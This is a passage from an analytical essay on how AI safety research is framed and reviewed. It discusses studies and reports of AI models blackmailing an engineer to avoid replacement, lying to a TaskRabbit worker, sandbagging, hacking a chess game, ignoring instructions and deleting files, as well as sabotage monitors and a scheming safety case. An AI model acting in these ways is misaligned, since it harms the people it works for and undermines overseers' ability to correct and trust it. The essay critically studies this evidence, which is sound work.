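Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. It wrote that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other ways out. It called another scenario, in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, "extremely contrived". Willison also quotes the caveat that the prompts put many important details right next to each other. A model that reads about its replacement and then immediately about an affair has a strong hint about what happens next.

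In a variant of the test, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. eWeek's *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be* reports a blackmail rate of 55.1% when the model thought it was real. The rate was far lower when the model thought it was being tested. This resembles OpenAI's finding, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic compared runs in which the model had reached different conclusions by itself, and whatever led to those conclusions may also have affected its behaviour.

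### What the headlines kept

The news stories reported the blackmail and the percentages, but many headlines left out that the company was fictional. Anthropic had already described an early version of the test in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, suggests a real engineer with a real affair, although the summary directly below it mentions a fictional test. The eWeek headline presents a result about particular models in a particular scenario as a prediction about all AI. Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, reports that "96% of top AI models" chose blackmail, but the 96% was the share of runs in which one model chose blackmail, not a share of the 16 models Anthropic tested.

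Nolan's June article quotes the caveats at length, which shows that a journalist could find them easily. But Anthropic's wording made the alarming reading more natural. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes the company defining agentic misalignment as models "independently and intentionally" choosing harmful actions, and attributing the blackmail to "deliberate strategic reasoning". "Independently" is a strange word for a choice that the researchers had narrowed to two options. Anthropic could have written "In a fictional scenario with few alternatives, most of the models we tested attempted blackmail", which would have been accurate and still worth reporting.

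The exercise was dramatic partly by design. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that it was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about such risks (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one person's account of a team project, but it explains why the researchers might prefer blackmail to a less dramatic form of disobedience.

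### Lessons from a chimp

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and take the risk of scheming seriously. The ape research began with exciting anecdotes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published these results.

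Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 includes an anecdote in which the model supposedly hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied about being visually impaired. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes what the system card left out. Researchers had told the model to hire a human, told it that it had a TaskRabbit account, given it a false name and a credit card, and carried out the exchange with the worker on its behalf. The model did make up the visual impairment, but the plan was largely the researchers'. Quanta Magazine corrected the essay four days after the date in its web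 address because an earlier version had misdescribed how the researchers guided the model.

A study of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, illustrates the lack of suitable controls. Researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model that follows instructions would be expected to do the same. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as good evidence, but the study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones.

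They suggest testing whether a menacing story makes ordinary behaviour look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. Few people would worry if it wavered between the two. But when a model wavers between finishing its work and shutting itself down, people may cite the result as evidence of a threat to humanity, even though the conflict between instructions is much the same.

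Critics of the blackmail study argue that such an elaborate scenario shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in real use. They are right. The 96% blackmail rate comes from Claude Opus 4's responses to one carefully designed set of prompts, and nobody can use it to estimate the risk to an actual company.

### The replies

An Anthropic researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that the field needed more rigour. But the researcher objected to the statement that the blackmail team "admit" in supplementary materials that the scenario encouraged bad behaviour, because the team had discussed this prominently. Nolan's article, published within days of the study, contains caveats that support this objection.

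The researcher's main defence is that the experiment was red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for failures. A team needs control conditions and realistic prompts to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, but a single clear case is enough to prove that safety training has not ruled out a behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude not to blackmail people, even in odd situations, but Claude still did.

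This is a good reason to run the experiment, but not to lead with a percentage. One transcript would prove that the failure exists. A rate suggests frequency, which this kind of test cannot measure. The rates do allow comparisons between models in the same scenario, and Anthropic could have presented them that way.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", since a model can play many roles, as an actor can play a gangster. The Anthropic researcher replied that users normally meet the model as a helpful assistant, so the apparent beliefs and aims of that role matter. Another commenter argued that nobody can define deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes. Both replies are reasonable for the body of a paper, but in a title or public post, "the model threatened to reveal the affair" describes what happened without requiring readers to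 accept a theory of the model's mind.

One critic of the blackmail study rewrote the scenario to resemble a routine change of AI supplier and ran three versions ten times each with Claude Opus 4. The model resorted to blackmail in one of the 30 runs, but in about half of them it tried to resist in other ways, such as by leaking the affair to other staff. The critic found this more alarming than the original result. When the critic removed an instruction in one version to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, the model showed no sign of trying to preserve itself in ten further runs. Removing the same instruction from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

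These samples are small, but they suggest that researchers could report such work better by varying the scenario and showing which details matter. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an essay that defends Anthropic's approach, similarly proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own initiative. Researchers could then compare their contrived prompts with the ones businesses write.

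### Caveats that go out of date

In June 2025 Anthropic also wrote that it was "not aware of instances" of agentic misalignment in real-world deployments of its own or other companies' models. That September, OpenAI called significantly harmful scheming a future risk that it was preparing for. Both caveats were reassuring, but they described the situation only at the time of writing.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real cases of scheming in more than 183,000 chat transcripts and screenshots that people had posted on X. They identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Some models lied to users, ignored direct instructions or got around safeguards, and some coding agents deleted important files despite measures meant to prevent it. The researchers found no catastrophic cases.

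The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so greater public interest probably does not explain the whole increase, though wider use of AI agents might. The category is also broad, since Shaffer Shane and colleagues include misbehaviour that a model made no attempt to hide. And 698 out of 183,000 is not a rate of scheming, because the team searched for posts that used relevant words.

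Later in 2026 AI companies disclosed more serious incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' computer systems or evaded controls. People disagree about how to interpret them. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, cautions against treating the agents' written reasoning as the thoughts of a plotter, since a language model produced that text in response to prompts. The incidents do involve agents taking harmful actions that nobody had requested, outside a fictional company, though none closely resembles an assistant blackmailing an engineer to avoid replacement. A writer who now repeats the June 2025 sentence without its date will therefore mislead readers.

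"Not aware of" was also weak evidence when Anthropic wrote it, because its value depends on how hard anyone had looked. If reviewers check n randomly chosen sessions and find no case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If a company checks 10,000 sessions this way and its customers run a million a day, there could still be as many as about 300 cases daily. Shaffer Shane and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody was monitoring scheming incidents across all AI models.

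A company can keep such a caveat accurate for longer by including the date and the search method, as in "As of June 2025, we had searched these records in this way and found no case." Apollo Research's *Scheming research* similarly lists its findings by model and date. According to its entry for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, the model sometimes falsifies data but is probably not capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming. Readers of that entry are unlikely to apply it to a later model.

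Alarming results go out of date too. The 96% figure is for Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic has since released several newer models. OpenAI notes that its study of o3 and o4-mini predates GPT-5. People can keep citing old figures, whether alarming or reassuring, in speeches and policy papers for years.

### Are warnings a form of marketing?

In autumn 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, left and warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. Several writers responded that such warnings help sell the technology. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) uses the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a product's power. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes a similar case.

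The argument that frightening claims help sell AI has some force. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a machine that could destroy everyone also sounds worth enormous investment, and that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that stories about rogue agents attract press coverage and impress investors. Quanta Magazine suggests that companies include frightening stories in system cards, which they publish voluntarily, because no advertisement would work as well. This could explain why the prompts are missing from the GPT-4 story, but so could carelessness.

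Claims about dangerous abilities can have the same weakness as claims about useful ones. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in 2026 because of its hacking skills, it reported that the model turned Firefox bugs into working attacks in 72% of attempts. One critic pointed out that the test used a copy of Firefox without some of its defences, and that the model nearly always relied on two bugs that had already been fixed. Without those two bugs, it fully succeeded 4.4% of the time. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport concludes that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone else has verified them.

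On the other hand, companies that sell software to businesses rarely advertise that it might blackmail the customer's staff. Warnings have also been costly. Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly decisions, which Mowshowitz reproduces, also includes refusing to sell to companies based in China and contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get approval before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. According to Fortune (2026), the company took both offline for everyone that evening.

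This last episode supports the defence less than it appears to. The government acted in response to a way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and did not justify a recall. A reputation for building dangerous models clearly can cost a company money, but in this case Anthropic chose a reassuring description once an alarming one had become expensive.

The evidence that the people giving the warnings mean them is better. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's prediction but values Coxon's account for revealing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. Marcus has no reason to flatter either company. Some of the strongest warnings also come from outside the companies, such as those from the researcher Nate Soares, whose essay the news site Zeteo published alongside Marx's.

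Much of the dispute continues because a warning can be sincere, profitable and wrong at once, so evidence about one of these does not settle the others. The following evidence could help show whether sales or belief mainly drives the warnings.

| Evidence | If sales are the main motive | If belief is the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Internal messages | Staff discuss danger as a selling point and worry less in private | Staff worry as much in private as in public |
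| A warning that loses customers | The company softens it | The company keeps it |
| A frightening result that later looks weaker | The company lets the first version stand | The company corrects it prominently |
| Timing | Warnings cluster around launches and fundraising | Warnings follow new findings |

None of these tests is perfect. Companies study a new model most closely just before launch, for example, so launches and new findings tend to coincide. Internal messages would be the most informative, but outsiders seldom see them. Jacobin's observation that warnings have not hurt business doesn't help much, because a sincere company could also issue warnings and prosper. A stronger test would compare sales or investment after a frightening announcement with those after an equally prominent announcement about a useful ability.

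The remark Willison reproduces suggests a motive missing from the table. A team that wants "visceral" results for policymakers may be trying to change the law rather than sell a product. Its members can be sincere and still choose the scenario, wording and number that will frighten people most. Readers should discount promotional framing for a cause just as they would for a product.

People can check many claims without first settling the speaker's motives. Anyone with paid access to a model can rerun a blackmail scenario, as the critic with the rewritten versions did. Outside experts can also examine reassuring arguments, as they have with a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Predictions that AI will kill everyone within ten years are much harder to check, so opinions about the speaker's motives carry more weight there than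 they should.

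## Reviewing a paper or a lab report

Reviewers are often the first people outside a team who have to read past the abstract, and they can request wording changes while the authors still need their approval. Conferences publish rules on how reviewers should treat limitations and overclaiming. Most reports from AI companies never go to a conference, but in 2026 several companies let outsiders examine their safety arguments and publish what they found.

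### Conference rules in 2026

Authors who submit to the NeurIPS main track must attach a completed checklist that covers claims and limitations, among other subjects. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" to some of the checklist's questions is "typically not grounds for rejection", and that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. The review form asks whether the authors have adequately addressed their limitations, and the reviewer either just writes "yes" or suggests improvements.

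Candour can also count towards a paper's score for quality. The NeurIPS (2026) criteria for the main track include whether authors are "careful and honest" about the strengths and weaknesses of their work. However, candour isn't part of the definitions of the overall score. The top score is for a technically flawless paper with "groundbreaking impact", and the example of a reason to reject a borderline paper is "limited evaluation". Reviewers can follow both instructions if they mark a paper down for its limited evaluation but not again because the authors admitted it.

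The NeurIPS main track also accepts negative results as one of five types of contribution. Such a paper must explain the failure through deeper analysis, change how researchers approach an important question and contradict a popular belief. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of SAE probes with simpler methods would probably have qualified, because many people expected SAEs to do better. A team that tried a plausible new way to monitor models and found that it didn't work might not qualify, although other teams could then waste months on the same idea. NeurIPS has some reason to be strict, since anyone can produce failures by trying bad ideas. But the rules still favour positive results, because a positive paper of the general type does not have to surprise anyone.

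NeurIPS may treat aggressive advertising of a paper under review as a violation, but only because it could reveal the authors' names to reviewers. Authors write a short summary for the general public after their paper is accepted, when the reviewers have finished. Accepted papers must also include a statement of competing interests, but researchers need not list the organisation they give as their main affiliation. A company's employee could therefore follow the rule without mentioning any shares in the company.

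ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language technology, can reject a long or short paper before review if it has no limitations section. The section does not count towards the page limit, so authors save no space by cutting a limitation. At NeurIPS, limitations in the main text count towards the nine-page limit.

ACL Rolling Review also gives reviewers two lists of common faults, one for reviews and one for papers. Several entries bear directly on caveats.

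| Code | Fault in | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| H6 | Reviews | Don't treat a negative result as a weakness; the bias towards positive ones "contributes to hype and overclaiming" |
| H13 | Reviews | Treat extra experiments as suggestions unless the authors' claim depends on them |
| H16 | Reviews | "Limitations != weaknesses"; explain why, if an admitted limitation invalidates the work |
| R2 | Papers | Look for claims wider than the sample, such as "LLMs" when the authors tested only one size of model |
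| R3 | Papers | Look for speculation presented as a conclusion |
| R4 | Papers | Look for misleading framing and overclaiming, such as concluding from a benchmark that models "understand" language |
| G1 | Papers | Expect important limitations in the abstract and introduction |

Authors can report a review that breaks such rules to the area chair, the senior reviewer who oversees it, so H16 has some force. G1 also helps a reviewer who wants a decisive caveat moved into the abstract.

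Neither organisation requires reviewers to read appendices, so they could miss a caveat like the one about the natural language autoencoder's leading prompt. ACL Rolling Review lets reviewers ask authors to move material into the main paper, but advises against calling its absence a serious weakness, because the change is usually simple. That seems too lenient for a decisive caveat, because if it stays in the appendix, most readers will believe something the authors know to be wrong.

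### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can check the main claim in five steps:

1. Write the claim down in one sentence, as the abstract presents it.
2. Find the evidence for it, and write the strongest sentence that this evidence supports.
3. Find every caveat that bears on the claim, including any in footnotes and appendices.
4. Decide whether each caveat narrows the claim, defeats it or is irrelevant to it.
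5. Ask for changed wording first, and for new experiments only if the authors want to keep a claim that needs them.

The NeurIPS review form begins with a summary that the authors should generally agree with, and that summary is a good place for the first step. If the authors object to it, the abstract was probably unclear. For the second step, the causal ladder that Joshi and colleagues use can help with claims about a model's internal workings.

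A caveat narrows a claim if the claim still holds for fewer models, tasks or conditions. It defeats the claim if the evidence doesn't support even a narrower version. The effect depends on the claim. "We tested only English prompts" hardly matters to a paper on English spelling, but it means the evidence doesn't support a claim that a safeguard works in every language.

Reviewers should ask for changes in wording before they ask for new experiments, because rewording takes little work and is certain to fix a mismatch between a paper's framing and its caveats. Reviewers can always think of another experiment, and NeurIPS reminds them that authors may lack the computing power to run it quickly. NeurIPS also asks reviewers to say what question a proposed experiment would answer, and a reviewer who can't say probably doesn't need the experiment.

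H13 exempts experiments on which the claim depends, so authors who say that their method is better than existing ones still need to provide a fair comparison. Some researchers will object that authors could too easily avoid a hard test by making a more modest claim. Casper, for example, wanted Anthropic to compare SAEs with other methods, and better wording alone would not have shown which worked best. If the modest claim is accurate but dull, the reviewer can still recommend rejection. ACL Rolling Review makes this easier by scoring "soundness" and "excitement" separately.

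### One invented review

Suppose a paper called *Catching Sabotage by AI Coding Agents* has this abstract: "Our monitor catches 92% of sabotage attempts by AI coding agents, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It is a practical safeguard for deployed agents."

The team told an agent to hide a flaw in its code on 500 tasks and gave it another 2,000 ordinary tasks. A second language model, the monitor, read each project folder and raised an alarm if anything looked suspicious. It raised alarms on 460 of the sabotaged tasks and 20 of the ordinary ones. The paper contains three caveats.

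| Caveat | Where it appears | Effect on the claim that the monitor catches 92% |
|---|---|---|
| The team tested one agent | Limitations section | Narrows it to that agent |
| The monitor takes four seconds per task | Limitations section | Irrelevant |
| The project folder still contained the instruction to hide a flaw | Appendix C | Defeats it |

Because of the third caveat, the 92% may show only that the monitor can detect a written instruction to commit sabotage. In Appendix C, the team reports repeating 100 of the sabotaged tasks without the instruction. The monitor caught 58 of them (95% confidence interval about 48% to 68%), which supports a weaker claim.

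The abstract's second sentence needs a separate check, because nearly all the work of a deployed agent is presumably honest. Suppose the agent sabotages one task in 1,000. Among 100,000 tasks, the monitor would raise

100 × 0.58 = 58 correct alarms

99,900 × 0.01 = 999 false alarms

Only 58 of the 1,057 alarms, about 5%, would be real, so somebody would have to investigate roughly 18 alarms for each act of sabotage found. A company might accept that if each check took a minute, but the paper does not show that it would be practical.

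The reviewer could write:

> This paper tests whether one language model can spot sabotage in another's code. The problem is important, and I am glad that Appendix C repeats some of the tasks and reports the result. My main concern is that the 92% in the abstract comes from tests in which the monitor could read the instruction to commit sabotage. Please replace the first sentence with "Our monitor caught 58 of 100 sabotage attempts by one coding agent, and raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary tasks." Please also explain the leaked instruction in the main text, and change "a practical safeguard" to "a possible first filter". I would raise my score from 3 to 4 for these changes, which need no new experiments. Keeping a claim about deployed agents in general would require tests of several agents, including on sabotage that nobody had requested.

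On the NeurIPS scale, this would move the paper from "borderline reject" to "borderline accept". The review credits the team for Appendix C because the reviewer might never have found the problem without it. Penalizing the team for the appendix would teach them to leave such things out next time.

It helps if the reviewer writes out the new sentence, because NeurIPS authors cannot submit a revised paper during the discussion and can only promise to change it. After acceptance they may edit the title and abstract, as long as the new versions do not "substantially differ" from the originals. NeurIPS presumably doesn't intend this rule to stop authors from correcting an inflated number, but a cautious author might read it that way. If the reviewer proposes an exact sentence, the area chair can approve it and later check that it appears in the final paper.

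### Whether reviewers reward candour

Direct evidence on this is hard to find. The closest study is *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026), which examines what reviewers commented on in 3,900 papers from two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The team used language models to split the reviews into separate opinions and sort them into 23 subcategories, such as the quality of experiments or writing. An average reviewer commented on about five subcategories, and a paper's reviewers together covered about nine.

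The subcategories that correlated most closely with the final score were the originality of the method and of the analysis, the experiments, the writing, comparisons with other work, and performance against the best existing results. Candour about limitations was not among them, although a reviewer might reward it under experiments or writing. A correlation can't show how adding a caveat would affect a paper's score, but this one suggests that originality and strong results matter more to most reviewers than candour does.

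Reviewers also make mistakes. In 76% of the papers, Deng and colleagues found at least one reviewer opinion that the authors disputed and the area chair's summary indicated was wrong. Most of these disagreements came from misunderstandings or missed details. The sample included similar numbers of papers from low to high scores, so the figure does not describe a typical year. Area chairs can also be wrong. Still, an author takes a risk by relying on reviewers to find a caveat in an appendix and judge it fairly.

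Organisers could test whether reviewers reward candour by giving them the same paper with and without a clear statement of its main weakness, assigning the versions at random and comparing the scores. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, and the one planned for 2026 concerns reviewers' use of language models. Without such a test, the instruction to reward candour is evidence only of what the organisers want, and reviewers may not follow it.

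### An outside review of a safety case

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case on Gemini 2.5 Pro and scheming. The argument had three steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
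3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a detailed review by six outsiders. The six spent about four person-months in total, each working about a day a week for three months. Together they had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. They relied on public documents. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

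They praised the main claim for being clear and for avoiding the harder problem of proving that a model is aligned. They called the evaluations "thoughtful" and the decision to release them openly "commendable". They also thought the safety case was more explicit than most public justifications are about structure, reliance on tests and the objections that might defeat it.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and listed doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's opinion. Some then traced ways a model used inside the company could cause harm, while others checked the cited sources or built counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the safety claim. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because authors tend to look for evidence that it is safe. Their first lists already included many of the problems they later developed, so a much shorter review might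 have caught a good number of them.

Their main objection to the first step was that people have caused enormous damage without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, the people involved had privileged access and ordinary controls failed.

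These examples are less decisive than they look. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted a definition that included losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital's loss was well below that. Both events were also accidents. They refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but they are weaker evidence about a scheming model, which would have to cause the harm on purpose and avoid being stopped. Such a model could perhaps do so with one bad update that looked like an honest mistake, and the safety case offered little evidence against this. Its stated support for the claim about human oversight was "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees.

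On the second step, Barrett and colleagues separated what the tests measured from what the company needed to show. They found moderate support for the claim that the model was not reliably stealthy on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth it would need in actual use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. Nobody had ruled out that the model had deliberately underperformed, and it might do better with tools or information that the tests did not provide.

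### From "almost certainly incapable" to "could not"

The reviewers also compared the safety case's abstract with the diagram of its argument. The abstract described models as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, while the diagram stated that an AI model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

The diagram omitted the hedge, and its claim was much broader than the text's. The text concerned harm through scheming by particular models used inside the company, while the top box of the diagram covered severe harm of any kind from "model X" in "deployment Y". Someone who saw only the diagram might think Google DeepMind had ruled out harm from human misuse or from honest mistakes by the model.

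The reviewers understood that the company had left out "by scheming" intentionally, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But the broader claim is harder to defend, since the CrowdStrike accident counts fully against it. That assumption doesn't explain why "almost certainly" is missing. A diagram needs short labels, but "Gemini 2.5 Pro, used internally, almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming" would fit in a box.

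The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a decision to deploy a model. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for such a decision or meant it as exploratory research, though the company cited it in the document that describes Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it was only research, some of their complaints, such as the one about missing numerical risk targets, are too harsh. Their criticism of the wording applies either way. The reviewers acknowledged that the gaps reflect the state of the field and that public criticism could discourage companies from publishing safety cases.

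The review also came late. It appeared eleven months after the safety case, whose conclusion Google DeepMind had expected to hold for immediate successors over about four months. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a review could go faster, but they note that with closer contact they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing information.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

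METR, the evaluator at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, has had more access. It has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose low risks. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and judged that the company had generally represented the evidence clearly.

METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, partly because a survey used as evidence was weak. A good reviewer assesses a conclusion separately from the argument for it, since the conclusion can be right even if the argument is poor.

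METR published two versions of that review, one of the report as it first received it and one that accounted for expected revisions. In the post that introduced them, METR (2026) recommended the first version. This is good practice, because if an evaluator publishes only a review of the corrected report, outsiders don't learn what the company was first prepared to claim.

Anthropic's August report led to a dispute about a single number. In the public version, the company described the speed-up that its researchers got from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read a less definite private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate in that version just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from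 figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both descriptions of 1.97 are true, but "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests that Anthropic was well short of a line it privately thought it might have crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could have learned of the difference between the two versions only with the help of someone who had read both.

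### Who can cut or delay a report

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to examine the private evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It says they should have no equity in the company they evaluate. SecureBio and Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators, but with less access and more limited rights to publish.

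In its headline on the announcement, the French technology site Clubic promised that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, correctly reported that Anthropic could not veto their findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stated in its opening sentence that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

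Three weeks later, METR showed how much a company can remove without a veto. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August and conducted about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They called the estimate very uncertain and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

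METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

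The notice is an unusually good caveat because it comes first and explains what is missing, but it can't replace the evidence. Without the removed material, readers have to rely largely on a benchmark that gives a figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's own models and 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. Anthropic's reason for the cuts is believable, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors, but outsiders can't check whether every cut was necessary.

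OpenAI made a similar announcement in November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI had let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Under the new agreements, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside the company on an agreed subject and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR had also run a pilot with four companies early in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that no redactions had affected its conclusions except where noted.

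| Work | What the outsiders could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on Google DeepMind | Public documents | It could comment on a draft |
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The companies' most capable internal models, including raw reasoning | Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
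| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

People with more access generally have less freedom to publish what they see. Barrett and colleagues could quote everything they read but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had better evidence in private. METR saw far more but could show readers only part of it. As a compromise, Barrett and colleagues recommend that a company with confidential evidence state that it exists, explain what part it plays in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. METR's list of removed evidence comes close to this.

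A delay can do as much harm as a redaction. If a company releases a model in March and an evaluator's warning appears in July, customers have used the model for four months without the warning. OpenAI can only ask for a delay, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree. Before starting work, evaluators should therefore secure a limit on how long a delay can last and the right to disclose that one occurred.

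Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that such arrangements are close to worthless because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, but it has accepted access and free computing from the companies it evaluates.

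Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack power. Amodei had compared them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's permission. However, Gyges wrote in September, and METR's conduct since then counts against the suspicion that it would protect Anthropic. In November it contradicted the company on the early warning threshold, criticised the wording of a public claim and announced that most of the best evidence was missing.

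Anthropic and METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk was low, which made it easier for Anthropic to tolerate criticism of its wording. They have not yet faced a case in which METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use, Anthropic disagrees, and the evidence that would persuade everyone else is confidential.

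## Weighing an author's caveats as a reader

Most readers have to judge a result from what its authors published, and often from an abstract or somebody's summary of it. They can't ask for a sentence to be changed, as a reviewer can, or inspect a company's private evidence, as METR did. Medical researchers have measured how easily judging results this way misleads people, because a doctor who overrates a treatment may give it to patients who would do better without it.

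### What spin does to expert readers

Researchers running a medical trial usually choose a primary outcome in advance, the main measure of whether the treatment works. If chance could easily explain the difference between the groups on that measure, the result is not statistically significant, and the authors may be tempted to stress something else. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) examined 72 reports of such trials, all published in December 2006. They counted as spin any reporting that, whatever the motive, suggested a benefit anyway or distracted readers from the nonsignificant result. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* gives later figures for 93 heart medicine trials.

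| Part of the report | Spin in the 72 trials from 2006 | Spin in the 93 heart trials |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 18% | 11% |
| Abstract: results | 38% | 41% |
| Abstract: conclusions | 58% | 48% |
| Main text: results | 29% | 38% |
| Main text: discussion | 43% | 38% |
| Main text: conclusions | 50% | 54% |

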